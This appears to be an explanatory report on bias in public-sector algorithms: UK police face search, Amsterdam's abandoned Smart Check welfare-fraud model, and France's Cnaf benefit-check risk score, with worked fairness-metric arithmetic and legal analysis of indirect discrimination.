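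By November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. A wrongful arrest linked to a retrospective face search has since emerged. Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Officers held Choudhury for nearly ten hours, although the suspect in the CCTV footage looked at least ten years younger.

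### What each remedy costs

**More varied training data** deals with the likely cause and can reduce false matches without losing correct ones. But developers need photographs of many people, and collecting them can violate their privacy. IBM drew criticism in 2019 for using Flickr photographs, without asking the people in them, to build a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. A police force also cannot retrain a vendor's software, so it has to wait for a new product.

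The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In its December 2025 summary, the department claims only that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The Cognitec software also had a setting, a threshold of 0.85, at which the laboratory found no statistically significant gap in false matches. A better algorithm will therefore help only if police choose a suitable threshold.

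Police can raise the match threshold at once and at almost no expense, but they will miss some suspects, and more in some groups than in others. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Missing a suspect also harms the victims of that person's crimes. In the test, 0.85 looked like a reasonable compromise, with 97.4% of people found and false matches in 0.2% of searches, though the best threshold for CCTV images may be different. A stricter threshold only for searches for Black women would even out the false matches, but it would openly treat people differently by race and sex, which British law rarely permits.

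**Human review.** A trained operator and then an investigator check each possible match, which takes staff time but lets police keep a low threshold. But the software has already selected the faces that look most alike, so reviewers get the hardest comparisons. More of these comparisons will involve innocent people from the groups with high false-match rates. Review can also fail because reviewers trust the software too much, and Choudhury's apparent age should have been an easy warning to spot.

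### Equality law and the official response in 2026

The Equality Act requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about live cameras, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. Since the laboratory's test, police can no longer claim ignorance about the national database. If someone claimed indirect discrimination, the police would have to justify the threshold they chose, and the withdrawn order would make it hard for them to argue that they had no alternative.

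The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO then audited a sample of forces and published its expectations of police in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the audit results as mixed.

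The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine face searches and check whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp, inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. They found that some officers relied on matches without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs in the gallery that they should have deleted, which left the people pictured at risk of a false match.

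In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked, in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), how the government would define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. The Home Office had expected the replacement algorithm to come into operation in 2026, but it will not be available to forces until 2027.

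## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model for bias before using it on anyone, corrected the bias it found and tested the model again on live applications. It then abandoned the project because the model had become biased against different groups. Few public bodies do this much. Rotterdam never checked whether a similar model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam gave the newsroom its code and test results.

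The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the national childcare benefit. Officials using a risk-profiling algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

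### How Smart Check scored applications

A caseworker normally reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit the applicant's home, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening.

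The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score mainly by adding a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised it. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, an enforcement officer then checked whether flagged applications merited investigation, a colleague investigated those that did, and a third employee ruled on the benefit.

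The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Over half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training data covered people who had already aroused suspicion, a problem known as selective labels. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation.

Data protection officers and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. In response to its comments, the city used fewer features and dropped age. The committee still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

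### The first model's results

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
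| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. But a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants was mistaken. A critic could use the same results to call the model unfair to either group.

The city chose to judge the model by false positive share, the percentage of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials were concerned about the harm of being investigated without cause and wanted groups to bear it equally. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency and neglected its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

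By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

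### Why the measures conflict

The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have applications that warrant investigation. The model catches a share of these true cases, known as the true positive rate or TPR, so it makes N × p × TPR correct flags. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate. If the FDR is a third, for example, there is one wrong flag for every two correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people with nothing to investigate, gives the false positive rate, or FPR:

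FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

Each group's base rate, the share of applicants with something to investigate, can be calculated from Amsterdam's figures. The false positive share equals the FPR multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, so dividing the false positive share by the FPR gives the share with nothing to investigate. This is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates are therefore about 47% and 60%. Subtracting the false positive share from the flag rate gives the share of the group correctly flagged, and dividing that by the base rate gives the TPR.

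| Part of the formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| FDR/(1 − FDR) | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| TPR | 0.444 | 0.592 |
| Product (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The products match the reported false positive rates. If the city had built a model that caught half of the true cases in each group, with a false discovery rate of 36% in both, the groups' different base rates would still have produced false positive rates of 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch applicants.

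This is an instance of a theorem. If base rates differ between groups and a model flags some people correctly and others wrongly, its false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate cannot all be equal across those groups.

The city's own measure has a related weakness. When more of a group's files are labelled "investigation worthy", fewer of its members can count as wrongly flagged. Suppose 15% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, the risk of a flag for those with nothing to investigate would be 28% in the Dutch group and 37% in the non-Dutch group.

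The theorem came out of the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had found a large racial gap in its false positive rates. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, meaning that the false discovery rates were equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the formula above to show that both findings could be true of the same data. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

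Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same in every group, the average score is equal across groups among people who reoffend, and it is also equal across groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

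### What the theorem does not rule out

Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which is only that the gaps cannot all be zero.

Amsterdam's own figures show that it was mathematically possible to narrow some gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants without widening others. If the city had cancelled one in ten flags against non-Dutch applicants at random, their flag rate would have fallen to 47.7%, their false positive rate to 39.5%, their false positive share to 15.9% and their true positive rate from 59.2% to 53.3%, all closer to the Dutch figures. Their false discovery rate would have stayed at 33.3%, because a random draw removes correct and wrong flags in proportion. This would hardly have been a good policy, since the city would have missed more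 errors and treated people differently by nationality.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that many models can come close to equality on all three measures if users accept a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. This is often easier when an office can flag only a few people. With Amsterdam's base rates, suppose a model caught 25% of true cases among Dutch applicants and 20% among the others, with false discovery rates of 40% and 35%. The false positive rates would be 14.8% and 16.0%, so no gap would exceed five percentage points. But the model would miss at least three quarters of the cases that warranted investigation.

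### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting its training data, which makes some past cases count more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives Kamiran and Calders's standard formula. Each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and label that would be expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

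In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, 600 are of people with Western nationalities and 400 are of people with non-Western ones. Half of the 1,000 are labeled "investigation worthy". If the label were unrelated to nationality, it would apply to 300 of the Western cases and 200 of the non-Western ones.

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
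| Western, not worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. The labels stay the same, and nationality is still not an input to the model. But features that predict the label only because they are linked to nationality stop being useful, since both groups have a base rate of 50% in the weighted data. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of its four kinds of cases in the same directions.

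The reweighting formula pushes a model towards statistical parity, which was not the measure the city had chosen. Ionescu and colleagues tested its side effects on 3,000 simulated medical datasets. In one set-up, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority had a condition. Reweighting made the shares of missed cases more equal, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, about 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. In welfare screening, the burden falls on people who are flagged rather than missed, so the group with the lower base rate is more likely to lose out because reweighting can increase its flags.

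In Amsterdam's tests on past applications, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after the correction, which made it a success by the city's measure. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially.

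Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. The city was more confident. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and according to the public register entry, it treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

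### The pilot and the end of the project

In a pilot from June to August 2023, Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening of all incoming applications, of which there were nearly 1,600. (The city's register entry lists the pilot's dates as April to July.) For the first time, its flags could lead to real investigations.

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. The later model also failed at its main task, because it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

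Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs in the city government, ended the project in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

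Screening went back to caseworkers, who had shown a bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that this also meant choosing a biased process. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in welfare decisions.

### Why the bias may have reversed

**The threshold was probably too low**, which would explain the excess flags. Over half of the training cases warranted investigation, but far fewer applications do in practice. If 7% of Dutch applicants warranted investigation, a model with the first version's error rates would flag 27% of all Dutch applicants, and almost nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. But a low threshold tends to increase wrong flags in every group, so it does not easily explain why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse considers this reversal harder to explain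 than the excess flags.

**The population had changed.** *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers the case where base rates change but, within each group, true cases and people with nothing to investigate keep the same features. It proves that false positive rates and true positive rates then stay the same, while flag rates and false discovery rates can drift. False positive share can drift too, because it depends on how many people have nothing to investigate.

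However, a fall in base rates would probably have pushed the bias the other way. In the earlier example, both groups had a false positive share of 15%. If their base rates fell from 47% and 60% to 10%, the share would rise to 25% among Dutch applicants and 34% among non-Dutch applicants. The Dutch share would be higher only if the non-Dutch base rate were above 31% while the Dutch rate was 10%. A more plausible explanation is that the features had changed. The model was trained on data about people the city had already chosen to investigate, and honest applicants in general may have quite different finances and housing.

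**Chance may account for some of the gap.** The strength of the evidence depends on the number of wrong flags as well as on the 22% figure. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the pilot wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a model that treated the sexes equally would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the pilot wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about once in 200 times.

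**The labels may have been wrong.** *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that mistakes in labels can make measured error rates higher or lower than the true ones. Amsterdam's first model correctly flagged about 354 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged about 177. If reviewers had mislabelled 50 of those 354, the true false discovery rate would be 43% instead of 33%, above the Dutch rate of 39.6%. The first model would then look worse for non-Dutch applicants on all four measures.

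Label errors could also help explain the pilot's results. Women and Dutch nationals had more wrong flags, as they did in the caseworkers' results. Staff may have judged applications from these groups more leniently when checking them, which would make more of the flags look mistaken. The published totals are not enough to confirm this.

### What outsiders could check

European data protection law barred the city from giving journalists the applicants' individual records. Lighthouse Reports instead wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, published by Lighthouse, describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind. The city returned totals for the model before and after reweighting, broken down by characteristics such as gender, nationality and parenthood.

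Lighthouse had to trust these totals, but it found no sign of tampering, and they largely matched the city's internal reports. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions. The totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so they could not settle de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

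### Corrections before, during and after training

Reweighting corrects the data before training. It works with almost any learning algorithm, but Ferrara notes that methods of this kind often offer no strong guarantee of how much accuracy a model will lose. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested corrections on artificial data designed to protect privacy and found that reweighting reduced accuracy less than the other methods applied before training.

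A developer can also change the training process. In adversarial training, the developer trains a second model to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. Ferrara considers corrections made during training the best at balancing fairness with accuracy. These corrections require access to the training process, which an organisation that buys its software may not have.

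Corrections made after training adjust the model's outputs, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. They take little work because nobody has to retrain the model. But to apply them, the office needs to know each applicant's group, and it openly holds the groups to different standards, which may count as direct discrimination.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight corrections on data about income, credit and reoffending, but did not include reweighting. The table shows one method of each type, used to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records. The gaps are between racial groups, in percentage points.

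| Correction | When applied | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Average gap in FPR and TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.6% | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| Weakening the link between race and other data | Before training | 64.3% | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial training | During training | 65.3% | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Changing predictions to equalise error rates | After training | 60.5% | 2.4 | 3.0 |

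The correction after training narrowed the gaps the most but lowered accuracy by four points. Results varied between datasets. On the income data, adversarial training cut the gap between men and women in favourable predictions from 18.1 points to 4.8 but widened the gap in true positive rates from 9.6 to 21.8. The correction before training narrowed both gaps, to 13.3 and 2.8. Corrections that prompted a language model generally did worse than these older methods.

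Li and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their test cases came from the same population as the training cases. Amsterdam's corrected model also passed its tests on past applications, then failed on new ones.

A correction can also do harm when there is already little bias. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested threshold changes on data from fields including lending, health and education. The changes narrowed the gap in flag rates in 9 of 14 cases where it had been over 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been under 5. Narla recommends measuring the gap before deciding on a correction, then monitoring the model while it is in use. The proposed monitor adds up small breaches of a fairness limit across batches of decisions, so a slow drift eventually triggers an alert. Narla has tested it only on simulated drift.

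## France's benefit-check score and the law on indirect discrimination

France's national family-benefits agency, Cnaf, has used a risk score to choose benefit recipients for checks since 2010. It pays family allowances, housing benefit, a minimum income called RSA and a top-up for low earners called the activity bonus. Every month, Cnaf scores all 13.8 million households that receive these payments, which include about 32 million people. Single parents, most of them women, make up 16% of the households and about half of those checked because of their score. Twenty-five organisations have asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to stop the scoring.

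### What the score predicts

The score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Investigators at the local benefit offices get a list of households ranked from highest to lowest score. They can depart from the list, for instance to plan an efficient round of home visits.

Cnaf's technical note on the model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), reports that the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024. Cnaf stresses that this was under 1% of its 31.5 million checks, but 92% of the 31.5 million were automatic corrections using data from other agencies. The score led to 46% of the 91,000 on-site checks, the most intrusive kind. During these checks, investigators can go through documents in the recipient's home, question neighbours and count the toothbrushes in the bathroom, according to *Mémoire en réplique*,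 a court brief by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case.

The label covers only overpayments, although a quarter of the money corrected through checks is owed to recipients. Cnaf justifies this by pointing out that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Most overpayments are mistakes, and only 7% of the checks prompted by the score end in a finding of fraud.

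### The old model and the new one

Cnaf built the previous model in 2018 from data for 2015 to 2017, and used it from late 2019 until the end of 2025. Cnaf refused to release the code, so the organisations had to base their arguments on versions from 2010 and 2014. The 2014 version raised the score of people who had recently separated, divorced or lost a spouse. It also used the number of emails a recipient had sent and the days they had logged in to the website.

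The model in use since January 2026 leaves out sex, nationality, address, earlier checks and records of behaviour. Cnaf published the model's source code on 15 January and explained its choice of data in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The agency kept a sensitive feature only if benefit rules could explain the feature's link with overpayments.

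Cnaf had better training data than Amsterdam. It used 12,000 files picked at random and checked in full, so the model did not learn only from people who had already aroused suspicion. Cnaf also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on the results of the checks it prompts, which prevents a feedback loop.

Cnaf uses two formulas. The first has 17 features and covers the period before Cnaf began to pre-fill income declarations with data from employers. The second has 11 features and covers the period since. Cnaf combines the two scores according to how much of the last 24 months falls in each period, and will stop using the first formula in March 2027.

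Both are logistic regressions, which work with odds. A risk of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed number, its odds ratio, and the model then converts the result back into a risk. The table gives some of the published ratios.

| Feature | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
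| Activity bonus above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Repeatedly correcting pre-filled income downwards | Not used | 2.9 |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a household with none of these features has a 5% risk. A single mother with irregular work gets €1,000 a month in benefits, including an activity bonus above €250, and has twice moved on or off RSA. The newer formula, which doesn't include her sex or nationality, multiplies her odds by 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8 = 8.4, giving her a 31% risk. A couple who both work and earn over twice the minimum wage have 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 times the starting odds, or a 1.7% risk.

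### Why single parents score higher

Single parents often receive several benefits to supplement one income. The amount of each may depend on earnings, the children's ages and who lives in the home, so there is more to declare and more room for error. Part-time or irregular work makes declarations harder because income changes from month to month. People on RSA with no earnings have less to declare, and Cnaf considers them a lower risk than people who receive the activity bonus.

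In the random checks, about 31% of single parents had a large, long-running overpayment, against 18% of all households, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group. That implies a rate of about 15.5% for everyone else, half the rate for single parents. The label may exaggerate this difference, because deciding whether a mother lives alone takes judgment, and investigators who doubt single mothers more than couples will find more "errors" among them.

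Cnaf says the new model doesn't directly penalise single parents. The feature that describes adults' work puts 98% of single parents in a broad category called "other situations", which has an odds ratio of 1. But that ratio is 1 by definition, because the formula uses the category as its baseline. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, so on this feature alone the odds for a single parent in "other situations" are 25% higher than theirs. The working group found the categories unintuitive and recommended that Cnaf explain or change them.

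### What Cnaf's own study measured

In October 2025 Cnaf's statisticians compared households scoring in the top 5% with all households that receive benefits. They also counted who had been checked in 2024 because of the older model. The organisations obtained the study and filed it with the court. La Quadrature reports these figures for the older model.

| Group | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks |
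|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Women alone with children | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Men alone with children | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Households on RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Households receiving the disabled child allowance | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Based on these shares, single-parent households were about five times as likely as other households to have a score-based check, although their risk of a large overpayment was only twice as high. This gap could arise even if the scores were accurate, because the checks go to the households with the highest scores, and a group with a higher average risk can make up most of them. Cnaf would need to compare the groups' false discovery rates to find out whether the model overstates single parents' risk. Its published plan for monitoring the new model includes each group's share of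 the checks, but not its false discovery rate.

The new model's results differ little from the old model's. Single parents receive 43% of its top scores under the formula for the earlier period and 40% under the formula for pre-filled declarations. Members of the agency's ethics committee remarked that the old and new results were similar, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). Cnaf replied that the structure of the benefits had not fundamentally changed.

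Cnaf expects to carry out more score-based checks, which would reduce single parents' share of them. The working group estimated that single parents would make up about 50% of households checked if Cnaf took the top 1% of scores, and 40% to 43% if it took the top 5%. The lower share would look fairer, but the number of single parents checked would rise fourfold, from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

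### Case 498440

Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France and the disability association APF France handicap, brought the case in October 2024 to challenge Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the score. Ten more, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, joined in November 2025.

The organisations argue that the score indirectly discriminates against women, single parents, disabled people, foreigners and poor people by putting them at a disadvantage without justification. French law protects characteristics that EU law does not, including family situation and "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation. In discrimination cases, claimants need only present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then justify its conduct. Cnaf argues that this rule applies only when there is an identified victim. La Quadrature cites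 EU judgments that let associations rely on the rule without an identified victim.

The Defender of Rights, France's equality ombudsman, told the court in October 2025 that Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. In January 2026 Cnaf called its own study neither reliable nor meaningful, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*. La Quadrature replied that the study covered all recipients in 2024, so it had no sampling error.

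The organisations argue that the score discriminates directly by sex. About 95% of the single parents who receive these benefits are women, so they say that a feature that targets single parents targets women. They cite EU case law under which discrimination is direct if a criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic. This looks like the weaker claim, because some of these single parents are men, and the study's rounded figures suggest that lone fathers were over-represented at least as much as lone mothers. A claim of direct discrimination by family situation fits the 2014 model better, since that model raised people's scores for having separated.

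Cnaf also argues that features such as income and household composition are essential for calculating benefits. La Quadrature answers that using family data to calculate someone's benefits does not harm them, but using it to select them for investigation does.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Cnaf says a human decides on every check, and points out that 37% of households with scores above 0.9 were not checked within a year. The organisations argue that the score is itself the decision, citing *SCHUFA*, a 2023 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision. Cnaf's working group recognised the danger of the score acting as the decision, noting that investigators checked almost everyone in the top 1%. The organisations also object that Cnaf analyses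 the records of 32 million people to choose a small number of them.

The organisations want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing that spring, but no ruling or referral appeared to have been published by early December. If the Conseil d'État upholds the older model, it must still consider a fallback request to end the scoring from January 2026, when the new model came into use.

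### Applying the European test of justification

EU equality directives allow a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage only if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. The directives may not cover this case, because the one on sex equality in social security excludes most family benefits and the one on race does not cover different treatment based on nationality. French law applies much the same test to a wider range of situations.

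**Particular disadvantage** is the easiest step for the organisations to prove. The study shows large differences, and a check is a burden even if it finds nothing. Cnaf has described a check as merely having to answer an investigator's questions, but the Defender of Rights considers it a source of worry, an intrusion into private life and a possible stigma.

**Legitimate aim.** Paying people the right amount and protecting public money are ordinary aims for a benefits agency. The Defender called sound management of public funds and the fight against fraud "legitimate objectives", and criticised the means. La Quadrature quotes the passage about legitimate objectives, yet claims that the Defender found no legitimate aim.

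**Suitability** depends on whether the score finds overpayments better than simpler methods do. In tests between April and July 2025, the new model found more overpayments per file than the old one, and the overpayments were larger. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that on-site checks led to an average correction of €5,730, compared with €470 for document checks. However, many on-site checks start from other sources, such as tip-offs, so the €5,730 average is weak evidence of how well the score works.

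**Necessity** means that no less harmful method would work about as well. Cnaf argues that its staff is limited and that random selection would merely shift the pressure to other people, such as households with no income. But it has compared its score only with random selection and a ranking by size of payment. It has not published a test of a model designed to find almost as many overpayments with fewer checks on single parents. When the working group asked what would happen with a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000, Cnaf said that it would have to build a new model to find out, and that this would be disproportionate. Necessity is probably the weakest part of Cnaf's defence, because an agency that has not tried the alternatives will struggle to show that none would work about as well.

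**Proportionality** in the narrow sense weighs the benefit against the harm that remains. Two thirds of score-based checks use documents only, and since March 2026 Cnaf has planned to leave at least 24 months between such checks on the same household, up from 12 or 18. These limits reduce the harm, but it still includes home visits to people who have mostly made honest mistakes under rules the state wrote. Pre-filled declarations may also weaken the case for scoring by preventing many of the errors.

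### Would random checks be fairer?

An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would require random selection for checks when there is no sign of fraud, regardless of family situation, income or benefits received. Under such a rule, single parents would make up about 16% of checks. Cnaf already checks 6,000 random files a year to estimate error rates.

The effect depends on how often score-based checks find a large, long-lasting overpayment. The ethics committee's minutes don't include this figure, so this example assumes that half of score-based checks find one in every group. Random checks would find such an overpayment 18% of the time overall and 31% of the time among single parents.

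| | By score | Random, same number of checks | Random, same number of overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households checked | 166,000 | 166,000 | 461,000 |
| Large, long overpayments found | 83,000 | 30,000 | 83,000 |
| Single parents checked | 81,000 | 27,000 | 74,000 |
| Single parents checked who had no such overpayment | 41,000 | 18,000 | 51,000 |

With the same number of staff, random selection would spare two thirds of the single parents now checked but miss almost two thirds of the overpayments the score finds. To find as many, Cnaf would need nearly three times as many checks, and it would needlessly investigate more single parents than it does now. If fewer than about 44% of score-based checks find an overpayment, it would instead needlessly investigate fewer. Cnaf could help the court judge whether the score is necessary by disclosing that rate for each group.

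Cnaf could also combine the methods, for example by drawing households at random from the top fifth of scores. That would spread the burden more widely and still find more errors than a random draw from all households.

### Testing for bias may need restricted data

Cnaf can measure how its score affects women and foreigners because it needs to know people's sex and nationality to pay benefits. It plans to monitor seven of the 26 characteristics protected by French law. The seven do not include ethnic origin or religion, and Cnaf can observe disability only through the benefits people receive. If the score singled out one ethnic minority among French citizens, this monitoring would not reveal it.

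The GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex, age, nationality or family situation. Some auditors estimate race from names and addresses instead of collecting data on it, but the prohibition may still apply. In a 2024 case that La Quadrature cites, the EU Court of Justice held that data can count as health data if someone could deduce a person's health from it.

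Under Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, developers of high-risk AI systems may process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Act's original version already made this exception for them. The new article extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

An organisation meets the condition only if it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to others. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why the processing was necessary.

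The privacy objection is that vulnerable people must trust an institution with information that could be used against them. A list of benefit recipients by religion or ethnic origin would be dangerous if it leaked or if a later government used it for another purpose. People who depend on an agency for their income may also not feel free to refuse to provide this information. Extending the exception beyond high-risk systems lets more organisations hold such data, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have deleted it.

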